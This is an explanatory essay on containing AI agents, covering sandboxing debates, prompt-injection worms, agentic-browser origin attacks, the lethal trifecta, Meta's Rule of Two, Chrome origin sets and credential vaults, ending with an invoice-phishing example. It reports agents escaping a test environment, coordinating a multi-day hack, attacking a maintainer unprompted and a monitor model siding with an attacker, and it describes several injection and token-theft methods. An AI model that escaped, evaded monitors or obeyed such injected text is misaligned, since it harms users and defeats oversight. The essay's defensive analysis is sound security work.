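Security engineers and AI alignment researchers disagree about how far these measures can go, and Green (2026) tries to adjudicate in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* The discussion grew out of incidents that became public in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a hack of Hugging Face lasting several days. Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2026), describes three incidents in which a misunderstanding with a partner had left internet access on. Only the OpenAI breakout is evidence of how strong isolation is, because in Anthropic's incidents the agents were never isolated from the internet.

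The security engineers in Green's account say good sandboxes already exist and the AI companies failed to use them. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thought that even a freely available model from 2025, with the right tools around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks. In his view, people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Alderson, writing before Green, argued that detecting an agent's misbehaviour does not contain it. He cited Anthropic's admission that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

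The alignment researchers reply that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, especially one that needs a lot of outside information. They conclude that the only lasting solution is to build agents that do not want to escape.

Green agrees with the engineers that the companies had not contained their agents properly. He therefore thinks no one can tell from the incidents whether the main problem was the models or the infrastructure. OpenAI had a team to secure its products but, in his view, effectively none with clear authority over the security of training and evaluation. In August the company said it was writing clearer rules about who could stop a run.

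Green does not think better engineering would settle the matter, because useful agents need access to information. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but somebody still has to inspect it. Green quotes an OpenAI engineer who says that thousands of researchers keep changing the company's training environments, and that each change can undermine the assumptions behind their security. Completely sealing an environment creates another problem, because the agent can then easily tell that it is in a test.

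Agents produce far more traffic than people can read, so Green expects other models to screen it. The screening model could be cheaper and less intelligent than the agent, up to a point, but the company would have to trust it, which Green calls another version of the alignment problem. He notes METR's finding that a model reviewing records of the Hugging Face attack often uncritically adopted the attacking agent's point of view.

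This argument is strongest for agents with broad access to the internet. A narrower gate needs less judgement, and ordinary code can do some of the checking. For example, the GitHub service for Claude Code's cloud sessions needs no model to check which branch an agent is changing.

Green worries most about obedient agents that people have already deployed. His example is Muse, a personal agent from Meta. It runs in a container, its model cannot see the user's credentials, and a component outside the sandbox decides which actions to allow. Green admires the design but still expects a worm to spread through it eventually, in the form of a message that takes control of one agent and makes it pass the message on to others.

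OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents, and its researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections. Green had not seen such a worm outside research when he wrote. One could spread through email and shared documents even if every agent carrying it stayed inside a working sandbox.

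## 2025 to 2026: Misuse of access that an isolated agent legitimately holds

Green's worm could spread because an email assistant has to be able to send email. The operating system can allow or block the assistant's process from connecting to a mail server. If it allows the connection, it cannot distinguish an ordinary reply from a message that sends the user's invoices to a thief, because both go to the same server, normally encrypted, and differ only in whether the user wanted them sent.

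A proxy that checks destinations has the same problem, as Anthropic learned when Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account at a permitted address. Similarly, a permitted mail server will accept messages addressed to anyone.

### What process isolation left to other defences on the web

Process isolation in browsers has the same limit. Three common web attacks work even when every site stays in its own process, so websites and browsers developed separate defences against them.

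In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a legitimate site's pages, for example by posting it as a comment. The browser runs the script with that site's rights because it came from that site. Websites prevent this by converting the characters that mark code, so that the browser displays the comment as text.

In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the user's browser submit a form to another site, such as a bank. The browser acts as a confused deputy by attaching the user's cookies, so the request looks like the user's own. To prevent this, banks add to their forms a secret value that other sites cannot read, and browsers can withhold cookies from requests that another site started.

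Phishing deceives the user instead of the browser. Warnings help some people, but a password manager that fills in a password only at the correct address does not depend on the user noticing a fake site.

An agent that browses for the user weakens these defences. A model can follow instructions in a page's text even if the text contains no code, so converting special characters does not help. If text on a malicious page leads the agent to make a payment, the agent can open the bank's real form, which contains the secret value. The browser then sends the cookies because the request comes from the bank's own page.

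In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers to see whether the agents respected the boundaries between origins (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). An origin is the combination of a protocol, a full host name and a port, so one site can contain several. Four agents read frames from a different origin than the page around them: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

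In Atlas, the researchers carried out the theft from start to finish. Their page contained instructions for the agent to include the contents of an embedded frame in its summary and type the summary into a form, which then submitted automatically. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Their simple injections failed against the other three agents, and they did not try to write better ones. In all four agents, the separation between origins was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox's AI mode, which gave the model only the outer page's text when the user clicked a button, was much safer but much less useful.

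Ordinary bugs can add to the problem. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions with agents. They assumed, as Chrome's designers do, that the attacker already controlled a renderer. That renderer could send a forged message to the more privileged process that ran the agent, and the process accepted it as the user's own request. In one demonstration, the attacker used the agent to retrieve a paper the victim had submitted to a conference. The privileged process could have prevented this with ordinary code that checked where each request came from.

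### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Since a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of the actions it permits, designers can instead limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. Loading an image or showing the user a link counts as external communication, since either can carry data in a web address.

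One add-on for GitHub, the code-sharing site, had all three abilities: it could read public reports that anyone could file, open the user's private projects, and publish changes containing what it found there. Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft. According to Willison, companies that fix such flaws usually do it by blocking the ways data can be sent out.

The trifecta does not cover sabotage. Suppose an assistant reads incoming mail and can delete messages, but cannot send anything. An attacker could not extract the user's data, but a hostile email could still make the assistant empty the mailbox.

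Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by extending the third condition to include any change of state. Meta based the rule on Willison's trifecta and on Chromium's Rule of 2, which likewise forbids combining three risky properties.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Exposure to untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Valuable access | Access to private data | B: can access sensitive systems or private data |
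| Way to do harm | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | C: can change state or communicate externally |
| What to avoid | All three in one agent | All three in one session without supervision |

Meta's rule applies until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer receives the earlier text. An agent that needs A, B and C in one session must at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

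Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam containing instructions to forward the inbox. Its designer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping it away from real mailboxes. To restrict C, the designer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Chromium's developers can often satisfy their rule by rewriting code in Rust, but an email assistant that cannot read mail from strangers is much less useful.

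An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the internet without private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The loss must be permanent because hostile text may still be in the model's context. Abadi and Fournet's design for Java similarly kept a program's rights reduced after untrusted code had returned.

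Both rules assume that an attacker may get past the model's own defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 (summarised in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). The newest models resist injection much better, but still not perfectly.

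Willison liked Meta's rule, but he later updated his post *New prompt injection papers* to object that an agent with A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally) can do harm even without private data. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads any web page and fills in forms anywhere, using a browser not logged in to the user's accounts. It satisfies the rule, yet a hostile page could make it post spam on hundreds of forums. Meta says the rule does not address spam or agents' mistakes, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

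The rule also protects poorly against an agent with its own aims. In Meta's example, a coding agent can access and change a company's live systems while filters keep out untrusted text, and the rule doesn't require anyone to supervise it. But in the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer even though no hostile text had misled it. Such an agent could do far more damage with access to live systems.

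Memory creates another gap, because the rule counts properties within a single session. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet combined facts from pages it had visited on different sites. They suggest that even a phishing page with no instructions could leave a false phone number for the user's bank in an agent's memory, and the agent might later give that number to the user.

### Chrome's origin sets

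Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an agent free to use any site is effectively a way around Site Isolation, because it can read data on one site and type it into another. Google therefore designed Chrome to keep two sets of origins for each task its browsing agent performs. The agent can read from origins in the read-only set, and can read, click and type on those in the read-writable set. The browser does not show the model any frames from other origins.

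An agent can move data only from origins it can read to origins where it can act. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping basket on another. Suppose the user is logged in to 40 sites, including these two. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any site to any other, along 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible routes. If the agent is limited to these two sites, with the recipe site read-only and the shop read-writable, only the route from the recipe site to the shop remains. A hostile comment under the recipe could still make the agent order the wrong food, but the agent could not read the user's webmail or act on it.

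The planning model can propose new origins but cannot approve them. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted page content, decides whether each one is relevant. When the agent tries to open a new origin, the gate is a version of the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that receives only a description of the proposed action. Google based the critic partly on CaMeL and on the earlier idea of using two models.

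Ordinary code makes some of the other decisions. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome restricts the model to known public addresses, because it could hide stolen data in a new one. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases and messages, Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" for the user. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described explicit human approval as a requirement before any high-stakes action.

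Users and administrators can also take part in these decisions. Comments in Chromium's code (2025) describe a setting that prompts the user about a new origin instead of relying on a server. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, administrators can list the addresses where the agent may or may not act.

Site Isolation depends on which site a renderer belongs to, which the browser can record, whereas an origin's relevance to a task is a matter of judgement. Chrome can enforce the origin sets in code, but a model helps decide what goes into them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how the gate determines relevance and how well it resists malicious input. The gate does not receive the hostile page, but the planning model does, and the page may influence which origins that model proposes.

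Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, which may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found soon afterwards that Gemini could read frames from other origins. Origin sets also cannot separate reading mail from sending it on a webmail site, because both happen at the same origin.

### Narrow credentials held outside the sandbox

A credential can allow some actions and block others, even when they share an origin. Many services issue tokens, which let a program act for a user without the user's password. A token's scope lists what it allows, such as reading mail but not sending it, and the token can expire after a few minutes. An attacker who copies such a token can read the mail only until it expires. But expiry does not limit what a deceived agent does before then, and the agent can usually get a new token for its next task.

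Anthropic did not want to rely on narrow scopes alone for Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. In an earlier design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the tokens. An attacker only had to make it read the environment variables, which are settings available to a running program, according to hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic points out that narrowing a token relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with it, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The company moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault, which works like this:

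1. The agent asks a proxy to use a tool and identifies its session.
2. The proxy gets that session's token from the vault.
3. The proxy uses the token to send the request to the outside service.

As with Claude Code's placeholder passwords, the sandboxed code cannot leak a token it never receives, but a deceived agent can still misuse a token that gives full access to the mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. An agent with valuable access therefore needs its token kept outside the sandbox to prevent theft and narrowly scoped to limit misuse.

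### One request to forward invoices

Suppose Dana runs a small company and has an email assistant that answers routine questions and sends invoices to her accountant. A message arrives in the accountant's name, giving a new address and asking for this quarter's invoices. It comes from a thief who wants to send Dana's customers convincing fake invoices. But accountants sometimes change addresses, and an honest message could use the same words.

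The assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so it should not act on this request without supervision. The table shows what each kind of limit would do if Dana used only that one.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | Crude requests, and possibly this one if the new address looks suspicious | A convincing message, or a lucky attempt among many | The assistant refuses some honest requests |
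| Framework policy that allows only known recipients | Forwarding to the new address | Harmful messages to people on the list | Dana has to approve real changes of address |
| Operating-system sandbox | A program in an attachment that tries to read Dana's other files | Forwarding the invoices through the permitted mail server | Set-up time, and some programs fail |
| Origin limits | Uploading the invoices to the thief's website | Forwarding them within Dana's webmail | Tasks that need another site may require approval |
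| Credential for reading and saving drafts only | Sending any message | A misleading draft that Dana sends herself | Dana has to send every message |

A broker outside the sandbox could make less work for Dana than the draft-only credential. It would hold the permission to send, deliver messages to known recipients automatically, and require Dana's approval for any other address. The assistant must not be able to edit the list of known recipients, because the thief could then ask it to add the new address first. The approval request should show the address and the attachments, because a general request to send email would not help Dana notice the theft. She could also call the accountant on a number she already has.

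The recipient rule works equally well whether the thief has deceived the assistant or the assistant has decided on its own to send the invoices. But it would not stop Green's worm, which could spread between people who already write to each other. To slow the worm, the broker would need another rule, such as a limit on how many messages the assistant can send per hour.

### Whether these permissions will become as unmanageable as Java's

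Java's administrators had fine-grained permissions too, and many gave up and granted everything. People who use agents could do the same. Roesner and Kohlbrenner favour limits built into the browser's design, but some of their evidence supports this objection. They cite research showing that people do not reliably notice warnings and become less careful after repeated prompts. They also note that users instruct agents in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, so designers cannot easily define a narrow set of allowed actions in advance. One proposed system relies on each website to supply rules for agents, which gives web developers more work and protects users only if the rules are correct.

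Meta accepts that some useful agents will not fit its rule well, such as those that work in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions. It hopes other models will eventually be able to supervise these agents. That would mean fewer questions for users, but it would bring back the weaknesses of relying on a model's judgement.

One reply is that permissions for agents can be written in terms users understand. Dana's assistant needs rules for only a few actions. A software update could change which permissions a Java program needed, but it does not change who should receive Dana's invoices.

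Another reply is that users don't have to write most of the rules. The same-origin policy protects people who have never heard of it, and Chrome is meant to choose the origins for each task automatically. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of Meta's three properties they involve, so that a framework can determine when to request approval. A sandbox can also allow routine work without prompting the user, as Claude Code's can.

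Automatic rules can still interrupt users too often. Parker expects Google to adjust the gate to reduce "unnecessary friction". Chromium's code includes a setting to check new places by site instead of by origin. A site is the coarser unit, and the one that Site Isolation uses.

The objection is strongest for agents with general-purpose tools, such as a shell, and for large organisations that need policies for hundreds of tools. It is weaker for a few serious actions, such as sending mail to a new address, because a short rule can cover them and the user can judge the exceptions.
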